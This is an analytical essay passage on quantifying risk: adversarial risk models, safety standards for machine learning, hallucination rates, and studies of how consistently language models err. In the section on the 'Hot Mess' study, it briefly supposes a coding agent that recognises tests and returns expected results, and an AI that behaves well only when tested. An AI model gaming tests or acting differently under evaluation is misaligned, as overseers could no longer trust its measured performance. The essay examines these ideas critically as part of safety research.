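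P(success given attack) is also ambiguous, because it depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose an attack on a site has a 10% chance of succeeding on nine days out of ten, and a 90% chance on the tenth, when most of the guards are away. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds 18% of the time, while one who waits for the tenth day succeeds 90% of the time. The site and its guards are the same in both cases, so an assessor can't choose between 18% and 90% without knowing how patient the attacker is.

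It might seem that a long record of past attacks would solve these problems, but Brown and Cox give an invented example in which over 2,000 attacks point the wrong way:

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is the greater weakness and strengthen the defences there. If this pushes both kinds of attacker towards B, the elite attackers' success rate will rise from 50% to about 91%, and the ordinary attackers' rate will double.

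Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in data with no adversary. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it treats every kind of patient better. In this case, though, the defender's own decision changes which attackers use which attack. The defender could have found the mistake by keeping separate records for elite and ordinary attackers, but would first have had to know that there were two kinds.

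### Where to spend a fixed budget

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared the best ways to defend several sites against chance and against a strategist who attacks wherever he can do the most damage. They assumed that each unit of money spent on a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategist. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

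An invented example shows why. A defender has 5 units of money to protect two sites, exactly one of which will be hit. A hit on site A would cause a loss of 100, reduced by 10 for each unit spent there, and a hit on site B would cause a loss of 80, reduced by 8 for each unit spent there.

If a random hazard is equally likely to hit either site, each unit spent on A reduces the expected loss by 5, compared with 4 for B. All the money should therefore go to A. This leaves potential losses of 50 at A and 80 at B, for an expected loss of 65. But a strategic attacker would choose B and cause a loss of 80.

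Against a strategist, money helps only if it reduces the larger of the two losses. The defender should spend the first 2 units on A, which lowers its loss to 80, the same as B's, and split the other 3 so that the two losses stay equal as they fall. In total, A gets 3.33 units and B gets 1.67, and the loss is 66.7 wherever the strategist attacks.

| Allocation | Loss at A | Loss at B | Expected loss against chance | Loss against a strategist |
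|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 50 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| 3.33 on A, 1.67 on B | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| In proportion to value (2.78 on A, 2.22 on B) | 72.2 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 72.2 |

Dividing the money in proportion to each site's value is worse than the even-loss split against both random hazards and a strategic opponent. It may look fair to the people who run each site, which is perhaps why it is common.

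The two methods sometimes agree. If the loss at site B were only 40, falling by 4 per unit spent there, all the money should go to A under both methods, because A's loss would still be 50 after the defender had spent everything there. The example also assumes a strategic opponent who knows how well the defender has protected each site. Real opponents may choose targets partly by strategy and partly at random, and some models allow for this.

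### How attackers respond to more defence

An attacker can also change how hard he tries. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled an attacker who decides how much effort to make after seeing the defences. He weighs the value of a successful attack against the effort it takes. More defence makes each unit of his effort less effective, so he may decide the attack isn't worth it or work harder to compensate.

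In one of their examples, the chance of damage to a single target is

P = a / (10 × (a + d + c))

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the security that the target already has. The attacker chooses the effort that maximises the value of success multiplied by P, minus the effort. If *c* is 1, a target worth 10 or less to him never attracts an attack. For a target worth between 10 and 40, any additional defence reduces his effort. If the target is worth more than 40, his effort first rises as the defender spends more, then falls, and eventually stops.

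Suppose the target is worth 500 to the attacker. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker's optimal effort is about 6.1, and the chance of damage is 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5 units, an analyst who assumes the attacker's effort will stay the same would expect the chance to fall to 3.3%. But the attacker roughly doubles his effort, to 12.5, so the chance falls only to 5%.

An estimate that ignores the attacker's response can make a defence look worse than it is, as well as better. For a target worth 25, the attacker starts with an effort of about 0.6 and a 3.7% chance of causing damage. If the defender spends 1.5 units, the same analyst would predict a 1.9% chance. In fact the attacker gives up, so the chance is zero.

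When there are several targets, the attacker can also shift his effort to those with weaker defences. Zhuang and Bier conclude that strengthening each target becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, and suggest that DHS may have overemphasised terrorism compared with natural disasters. They don't extend this criticism to intelligence or border security, which can protect many targets at once.

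They also find that the defender generally does better by letting the attacker see the defences than by keeping them secret. A defender who has planned for the attacker's response benefits if the attacker sees the defences and gives up. Estimates can still be self-defeating, because a leaked ranking of likely attacks may only show the attacker what the defender isn't ready for.

The model assumes that both sides know each other's values and abilities, which real attackers and defenders rarely do. Zhuang and Bier intended it to give qualitative insights rather than numbers for particular decisions. An analyst shouldn't take the 5% literally, but should at least ask whether a new defence is more likely to discourage attackers or make them try harder.

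### What survives of the case for PRA

Brown and Cox criticize analysts for assigning a probability to an attacker's decision without first working out how he makes it. They don't claim that it is impossible to model what he may learn, and a PRA that works out how he decides avoids much of their criticism.

Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) had already proposed a similar method in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*. For each terrorist group, analysts estimate how likely the group thinks each attack is to succeed and how much it would value success. They multiply the two to get the attack's expected utility to the group. The probability that the group chooses a particular attack, if it attacks at all, is that attack's expected utility divided by the total for all the attacks.

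Suppose a group values success in either of two attacks at 100, and thinks A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B a 60% chance. The expected utilities are 30 and 60, so the probabilities of attack are one third for A and two thirds for B. If a new defence reduces B's chance of success to 30%, both attacks have an expected utility of 30 and a probability of one half. Some of the threat therefore moves to A in the model. Paté-Cornell and Guikema recommend that analysts update the model after each period, as both sides learn. The probability of each attack is now an output of the model, as the NRC committee wanted, and the method is still a form of PRA.

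The rule that turns utilities into probabilities is rather arbitrary, though. Paté-Cornell and Guikema explain that analysts who knew a group's preferences with certainty could give its best option a probability of 100%. Spreading the probability across options reflects their uncertainty. But the rule gives one third and two thirds whether the analysts are almost certain or guessing. The result also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 30 to both utilities would change the probabilities from 33% and 67% to 40% and 60%, even though the group's preferences would stay the same. The direction of the change after a new defence is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

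PRA is still useful for estimating what happens after the attacker has made his choices. Engineers can measure how often a detector misses a given amount of a pathogen, and doctors can estimate how many infected people will survive with treatment. The attacker may choose the pathogen and the amount, but he can't choose the survival rate. Models of strategic attackers need such numbers too. Brown and Cox's own example starts with a 30% and a 60% chance of success, which somebody would have to estimate.

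Expert judgement is harder to defend. Brown and Cox cite research on forecasts of what other countries and political leaders would do, in which experts' probabilities were slightly less useful than random guesses. If so, this is also a problem for their own method, because somebody has to judge what an attacker could find out. They can reduce the problem by considering a range of possibilities, but the range may leave out the one that matters.

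They would therefore rather spend money on resilience, meaning a system's ability to keep working or recover after a disruption, than on experts' guesses about where the next attack will come. A power grid that can lose a substation without a blackout is safer against both terrorists and storms. The defender still has to decide which parts of the grid to strengthen, but that decision depends less on predicting the attacker.

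Revised estimates work much better when attacks are frequent. If a company adds a filter to its chatbot and thousands of people try to get past it every day, the company can see the success rate fall, then rise again as people find new methods, and update its estimate within weeks. It will still miss successful attempts that it can't detect. Parnell and colleagues note that bioterrorist attacks have been so infrequent that there is little data on them. DHS can ask its experts for new probabilities after every new vaccine, but it may have to wait decades to learn whether those estimates were right.

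## Are machine-learning errors random or systematic failures?

A company can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in an afternoon, so it soon has more data on the chatbot's failures than DHS is likely to have on bioterrorism. Safety engineers disagree about how to use such data, even when nobody is attacking the system. Some would treat a model's error rate much like a valve's failure rate. Others object that programs don't wear out as valves do, so methods that suit valves will give misleading results for programs.

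Suppose a newspaper uses a language model to check biographical facts. A reporter asks when a little-known painter was born, and the model gives a precise but wrong date. An engineer would want to know whether the failure is random or systematic.

The distinction between random and systematic failures comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, quotes the definitions in ISO 26262. A random hardware failure can occur unpredictably during a part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a definite cause, which engineers can remove only by changing something such as the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation.

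Engineers class software failures as systematic because software doesn't wear out. A relay may work today and fail tomorrow because its contacts have corroded, and a new relay of the same type will solve the problem. But if a program divides by zero whenever a tank is empty, every copy will do so, and somebody has to correct the code because reinstalling it won't help.

### Budgets for hardware, rigour for software

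For random failures, engineers set the highest failure probability they can accept for the whole system and divide it among the parts. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with the strictest for functions whose failure would do the most harm. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency stop, each level limits the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give the limit as 0.1 for SIL 1 and 0.0001 for SIL 4. Each level is ten times stricter than the one before.

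The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the consequences of a failure, whatever the technology. Braband and Schäbe expect that a nursing robot that gives patients medicine would need a SIL, while an assistance system that a person can always override normally wouldn't.

For systematic failures, the standards rely on a careful development process that becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that neither standard requires engineers to estimate a failure probability for new software. ISO 26262 instead assumes that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Aircraft engineers similarly check hardware against numerical limits and deliberately leave software out of the calculation.

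An annex to IEC 61508 describes one way to estimate a program's failure probability from records of its past use. According to Kaindl and Kramer, a program written for SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation, provided nobody has changed it.

Leaving out the number works fairly well for conventional software, because a programmer can fix the line that divides by zero and leave most of the others alone. A neural network's answers depend on a very large set of weights, the values that training adjusts, so there is no single line to fix when it gets the painter's date of birth wrong. Further training to correct that date may change other answers too. The newspaper will therefore have to accept some errors, and it needs to know how many.

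### Three positions on machine learning

Khlaaf argues that a model's failures are systematic, like those of other software, so techniques for random hardware failures don't suit them. One such technique is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The analysis can miss harm that arises from how the whole system behaves. Khlaaf also argues that measuring software failures as if they were random wouldn't help engineers find the design problems behind them.

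Khlaaf is right that an error rate doesn't explain the errors. If a model gets 3% of birthdays wrong, an editor still won't know whether to blame the training data or the design. But the editor can use the 3% to decide whether reporters should check every date. Khlaaf's own example of a risk rating includes a numerical likelihood, which an assessor probably couldn't estimate without counting failures of some kind.

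Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, take nearly the opposite view. They regard a machine-learning model as a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to a set of points. A fit based on a limited sample will contain some error, so they would assign part of the system's budget for random failures to the AI. For a SIL 1 function, which has a limit of 0.1, they suggest 0.05 each for the hardware and the AI.

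In Braband and Schäbe's example, a system sorts objects into "left" and "right" by measuring a single quantity. Measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system classifies an object as "right" if its measurement is above a threshold. Suppose it is dangerous to mistake a left object for a right one. Engineers can calculate how often this will happen from the mean and spread of the left objects' measurements, but they have to estimate both from a sample. They therefore divide the AI's 0.05 in half, with 0.025 for the sorting error and 0.025 for the possibility that the estimates are wrong.

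With these figures, the threshold has to be about two standard deviations above the mean for left objects. For SIL 4, the same split would allow a sorting error of only 0.000025, which puts the threshold about four standard deviations above the mean. Hardly any sample contains measurements that extreme, so the calculation depends almost entirely on the bell curve still being accurate there. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that their example assumes the shape of the distribution is known, an assumption engineers would have to justify in practice.

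They also accept that a model can have systematic flaws. If someone fits a straight line to points that lie on a curve, collecting more points won't help. For critical systems, they advise restricting the types of model that engineers may use, or adding a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and can block it.

Delseny and colleagues argue that machine-learning models have both random and systematic errors. Because software standards cover only systematic errors, they want new standards under which a model's specification might include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware specification does. The proposal is sensible, but their reason for it is less convincing. They call machine learning stochastic by nature. This is true of training, since a different sample of training data would have produced a model with different mistakes. But the newspaper uses one particular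 model, and chance in its training doesn't make it get the same input wrong one time and right the next.

### What the newer standards do

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can occur when nothing has broken. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that engineers look for functional insufficiencies, which are limits on what a system can do, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, a detector might recognise most pedestrians but miss one who is carrying a large mirror. The computer and the code are working as designed, so there is no fault for the older standards to address. Those standards still apply to faults in the computer that runs the model.

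Engineers who follow ISO 21448 also set a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, so they can set a limit on how often the detector misses pedestrians without classifying the misses as random.

A more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. They describe it in terms of weaknesses, such as poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, and remedies, such as redundancy and robustness testing. It was still a draft in November 2024, when Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) published *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation.

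ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which covers functional safety and AI in general, is a technical report, so it gives guidance but doesn't set requirements. Ullrich and colleagues note that its approach doesn't depend on any particular type of AI or hardware. Pavlitska and colleagues say that, for vehicle cameras, it lists properties that matter for safety, including whether engineers can specify the task and how well the model performs when conditions change. ISO and IEC also began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the report.

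Ullrich and colleagues think that neither functional safety nor ISO 21448 deals adequately with AI. They want assurance to rely much more on data, including checks during use that inputs still resemble the training data. Engineers could then compare a measured failure rate with the acceptance criterion, but only if a model with systematic errors can have a failure rate.

### Where a fixed model's failure rate comes from

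Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows that it can. Many models stop changing once training is over. Such a model is a fixed function, which means that the same input always produces the same output, and its answer to any given input is either always right or always wrong. The chance lies in which inputs the model receives:

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

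P(x) is how often input x occurs in use. Engineers call the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, the operational profile. Suppose the newspaper's model gives the right birthday for every famous person but the wrong one for half of all little-known people. If 2% of the arts desk's questions are about little-known people, the model gets 1% of the desk's questions wrong. If 40% of the questions for a local history column are about little-known people, it gets 20% of the column's questions wrong.

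Language models usually also add randomness in how they choose words. The model might get the painter's birthday right three times out of ten, but that 30% depends on its weights and settings, which don't change between tries. Engineers can therefore multiply the frequency of each question by the model's chance of answering it wrongly, and add up the results.

In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a car's detector misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where the car meets about one obstacle a minute, the detector misses 0.06 an hour. In the countryside, where the car meets one an hour, it misses 0.001. The same detector's hourly miss rate therefore differs by a factor of 60 between the two settings. Kaindl and Kramer compare this with hardware, whose failure probability varies with temperature.

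This largely reconciles the three positions. Each wrong birthday has a cause that engineers can remove only by changing the model or its data, as Khlaaf would expect. The system still has a failure probability that engineers can enter in a fault tree, as Braband and Schäbe propose, but this probability applies to the model together with its users. During use, the random error that Delseny and colleagues find in models comes from the inputs and sometimes from the random choice of words. All of this also applies to conventional software, which is why the annex to IEC 61508 can use past operation as evidence.

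A fixed function can still behave very differently from a worn relay over repeated attempts. Pai's example is a warning system for aircraft on the ground, which looks for "No Entry" signs. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of 12 camera images, and it may miss no more than one sign in 5,000. If the model misses the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 1 in 20,000, well within the limit.

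But the 12 images all show the same sign, often from nearly the same angle, so a model that misses it in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the worst case, the model misses one sign in ten in all 12 of its images. The system then fails 500 times as often as the limit allows, although the model's score on single images is the same as it would be with independent errors.

Pai accepts that the images aren't independent. He uses the calculation only to set requirements, and says that engineers must then test the system on data that aren't independent, even if the model meets its target for single images.

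### Why language models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes several causes of the kind of mistake the newspaper's model makes. Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that they can't be inferred from a pattern. The painter's birthday is one, so the model has to guess it unless it appeared in its training data. Models rarely make mistakes about facts that many people have written down, such as Einstein's birthday. Other hallucinations occur because the model is poorly suited to a task, such as counting the letters in a word. A model may also repeat falsehoods from its training data, such as conspiracy theories.

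These errors all have definite causes, so they would count as systematic failures under ISO 26262. Even so, analysts can estimate from the training data how often a model will hallucinate arbitrary facts.

The estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised for judging how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The proportion of such mentions, 20%, is called the singleton rate. In further text from the same source, about 20% of birthday mentions would be for people whose birthdays the training text never mentioned. If a reader going through the training text were still often finding new people near the end, many more must remain.

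*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that this leads to errors in a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur. Such a model must give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that were not in its training data. It can't tell which of them are true, and each person has one right date and at least 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the statements it makes up will be false. This would happen with any architecture, even if the training text contained no mistakes.

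*Innovation* (2026) restates the result, giving a hallucination rate roughly equal to the probability of facts missing from the training data. This assumes that no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than any other, and it is accurate only if unseen statements vastly outnumber the training examples. Birthdays fit these assumptions quite well, but many other facts don't. For example, a model can often make an informed guess about a painter's nationality from her name.

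The newspaper couldn't simply use 20% as its error rate. The estimate is for a model that has only learned to predict text, and developers usually train a model further before they release it. Kalai and Vempala suggest that this training may be necessary to reduce such hallucinations. It could, for instance, teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. The estimate also applies to a mix of people like the one in the training text. Reporters may ask about little-known people more often, because they are more likely to know famous people's birth dates already.

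Under the same theory, the court decision that a chatbot invented for a lawyer may have a different cause. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once in its training data, which they say include references to books and articles. If well-known court decisions also tend to appear more than once, the invented one needs another explanation, such as a poorly suited model. An engineer who treated both hallucinations as random failures with a known rate might never look for that cause, and so might miss a chance to remove it.

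### What 3,000 correct answers show

Suppose the sports desk tests the model on 3,000 of its own questions and finds no errors. Under the statistical rule of three, a system with no failures in *n* independent demands has a failure probability below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 questions, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

If the model failed on average once in 1,000 questions, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make such a run less likely. The sports desk can therefore rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, accepting a 5% risk of being misled by luck.

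The same rule shows how much testing each SIL would need:

| Level | Highest probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

These are the minimum numbers of tests. If the sports desk found one error in its 3,000 answers, the limit would rise to about 1 in 630. For systems that run continuously, Braband and Schäbe say SIL 4 requires 300 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take one machine about 34,000 years, or 10,000 machines more than three years. They conclude that engineers generally have to analyse the model itself as well as test it.

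Theory can't yet replace much testing. Researchers have derived generalisation bounds, which use a model's results on its training data to set an upper limit on its error on new inputs. For a fairly complex model, Delseny and colleagues calculate that a bound accurate to 1 in 100,000 would need about 10^15 training examples. Kaindl and Kramer hope to use such bounds in safety assessments, but say the available ones still differ from measured errors by orders of magnitude. Testing is usually the better choice, although it can only set an upper limit on the failure rate for the inputs it covers.

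The tests also have to be independent. If the sports desk asked 100 questions 30 times each, and the model always gave the same answer to the same question, it would have only 100 independent results. The limit would then be 3%, not 0.1%. The results also apply only to the model tested. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, changes the weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. A company that updates its model every month may never collect enough evidence on any one version.

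Even a test with no failures stops being useful when the operational profile changes. The sports desk's questions were all about famous athletes. If the arts desk starts to use the model, and 2% of its questions are about little-known people, the failure rate there will be 1%, ten times the limit from the test. The model hasn't changed and all 3,000 answers are still correct, but the sports desk measured the failure rate for a different set of questions.

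The newspaper could test the model again on the arts desk's questions, but engineers can't list every situation a self-driving car might meet, or say how often each will occur. Burton therefore regards any measured failure rate for such a system as an approximation. Pai recommends that engineers also consider how long the mix of inputs is likely to stay the same, because the failure probability is constant only for that long.

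Pai also suggests including abnormal inputs in the profile and counting the resulting failures in the overall error rate. This should work for fog or a dirty lens, because engineers can measure how often they occur. But it won't work for inputs that an attacker selects to make the model fail, since ordinary users may hardly ever enter them.

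## Do more capable models fail erratically or consistently?

Suppose a reporter asks a model for a painter's date of birth 30 times. The model might give the right date most times and a wrong one now and then, in which case she can take the most common answer. Or it might give the same wrong date all 30 times, and repeating the question will only make her more confident in it. The model's error rate doesn't show which kind of error it makes, and researchers disagree about which kind becomes more common as models improve.

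The dispute began with a blog post in which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that fears about superintelligent AI usually assume it would be "supercoherent", pursuing a single goal very consistently. He wrote that people, though apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour. He suggested that AI systems might also become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

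### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

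Suppose a coding agent attempts a task 30 times and passes a test in 24 of them. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.8 and its error is 0.2. Bias² is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80%. If the agent failed the test all 30 times, all of its error would be bias and error-incoherence would be 0.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems and unit tests check the result. They also asked models safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason in writing before they answer.

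The clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more erratic but about as accurate. This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because a question may have several answers that look plausible only after a long argument.

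The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions their errors became more consistent, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they had apparently learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

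Averaging several o4-mini answers on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, but didn't change bias. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors only slightly more consistent, and didn't help Sonnet 4 at all.

### Would failures look like industrial accidents?

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure may look more like an industrial accident than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, which a capable model might pursue consistently.

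If they are right, assessors could lean more heavily on failure rates. But the study can't support much of that inference. Bias is a distance from a known right answer, which multiple-choice questions have and hidden goals don't, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. A coding agent that learns to recognise the tests and return the expected results would pass them all, and this method would record no error. An AI system that behaved well only during tests would also look fine. (Whether any do is a separate question.)

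Bias also doesn't imply a goal. A model that gives the same wrong birthday 30 times isn't trying to achieve anything. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors as the analogue of misalignment, even though many of them come from ignorance.

Error-incoherence is also an average, and the most frequent errors may not be the most harmful. Suppose an accounting agent makes 990 scattered typing mistakes in a year and sends ten payments to the same wrong account. If every error counts equally, 99% of them are erratic, but the ten payments could cost more than all the typing mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

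The longest published critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the word "incoherence" because a model that hardly ever fails would count as very incoherent if its variance were tiny and its bias even smaller. A broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also disputes a theoretical argument in the study, which is based on the vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems that act as optimisers. The share that write grammatical English is also vanishingly small, yet developers have trained many such systems.

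One of the researchers replied that the name had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially of superintelligence. The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence", which seems about right.

### A problem with the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the study's data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more technical problem. On multiple-choice questions where each answer is a single letter, error-incoherence is close to 1 whenever the model's most common answer is right, however rarely it gives another. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum error-incoherence score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125.

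Over a whole test, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. In an invented test of ten questions, each asked nine times, a small model gets five questions wrong every time and answers the other five correctly six times out of nine. Fifteen of its answers differ from its usual ones and 60 are wrong, so its score is 0.25. A larger model answers all ten questions correctly eight times out of nine. Only ten of its answers differ from its usual ones, but these are its only errors, so its score is 1. The larger model therefore scores as four times as incoherent, even though its answers vary less.

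Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of MMLU, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The claim that larger models can be more erratic on hard questions therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

The finding about reasoning length seems more reliable. Error-incoherence rose on questions that take longer reasoning, even though models are less accurate on those questions and lower accuracy alone should reduce error-incoherence.

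### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the study. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the recent GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with 175 short questions. They asked each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model's answers to a question fell into only 1.06 positions. The researchers chose questions, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, that have a clear meaning and an obvious or important answer. They don't claim to have proved that the models are coherent.

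Fine-tuning on a narrow task could destroy this consistency. GPT-4.1 described itself the same way every time, but after fine-tuning on insecure code it gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

Agents on longer tasks are less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers turned off the random choice of words where the settings allowed, but small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can still change the result. Even a model with fixed weights may therefore not always give the same output for the same input in practice.

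Measured instability can differ between sets of runs of the same agent. When agents repeated 50 tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of tasks on which an agent's result varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. In a separate run of the same Sonnet agent on the 87 tasks from which those 50 were drawn, the share was only 25%.

Capable models thus seem fairly consistent on short, clear questions and more erratic on long tasks. Neither study repeats the original experiment, and both count changes between right and wrong answers as well as differences among the errors.

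### When voting helps

Engineers often use redundancy against failures, for example by fitting three sensors and trusting any two that agree. The equivalent for a language model is to ask several times and take a majority vote. If a model gets every question wrong 20% of the time, independently on each try, a majority of five is wrong when at least three answers are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

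If a model answers each question five times, and each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote reduces the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If the model instead gets the same fifth of the questions wrong every time, all five votes on those questions are wrong and the error rate stays at 20%.

Voting can even increase the error rate. Suppose a model always answers two thirds of the questions correctly, but on the rest gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers raises the error rate on those harder questions from 60% to 68%. The table compares the three models, using Graham and colleagues' approximation for error-incoherence.

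| Model | Error, single answer | Error, majority of five | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 20% of the time on every question | 20% | 5.8% | about 1 |
| Always wrong on the same fifth | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Wrong 60% of the time on a third | 20% | 22.8% | about 0.67 |

In the last row, most of the error counts as variance, but voting still increases the error. To know whether voting will help, an engineer needs to check how often the model's most common answer is right.

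Repeating a task and keeping the most common result is harder for agents because, as Hägele and colleagues mention, many actions are irreversible. An agent can't make a payment five times, for example. It could vote on a plan before acting, but that wouldn't correct a mistake made while carrying it out.

### Different models, same mistakes

When one model repeats a mistake, asking a different model can expose it. In one case in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), models had to apply a rule with nested exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly declared one person ineligible in all three runs, GPT-5-mini did so in two of three, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. The sample is tiny, and the paper promotes a rival tool. A majority vote of the four models would still usually have declared the person ineligible.

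Much larger studies have found that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked among them at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that progress may be making redundancy less useful.

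Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, a possibility that *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises, or from questions that are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the effect. He had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, then calculated how many independent votes they were worth:

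effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

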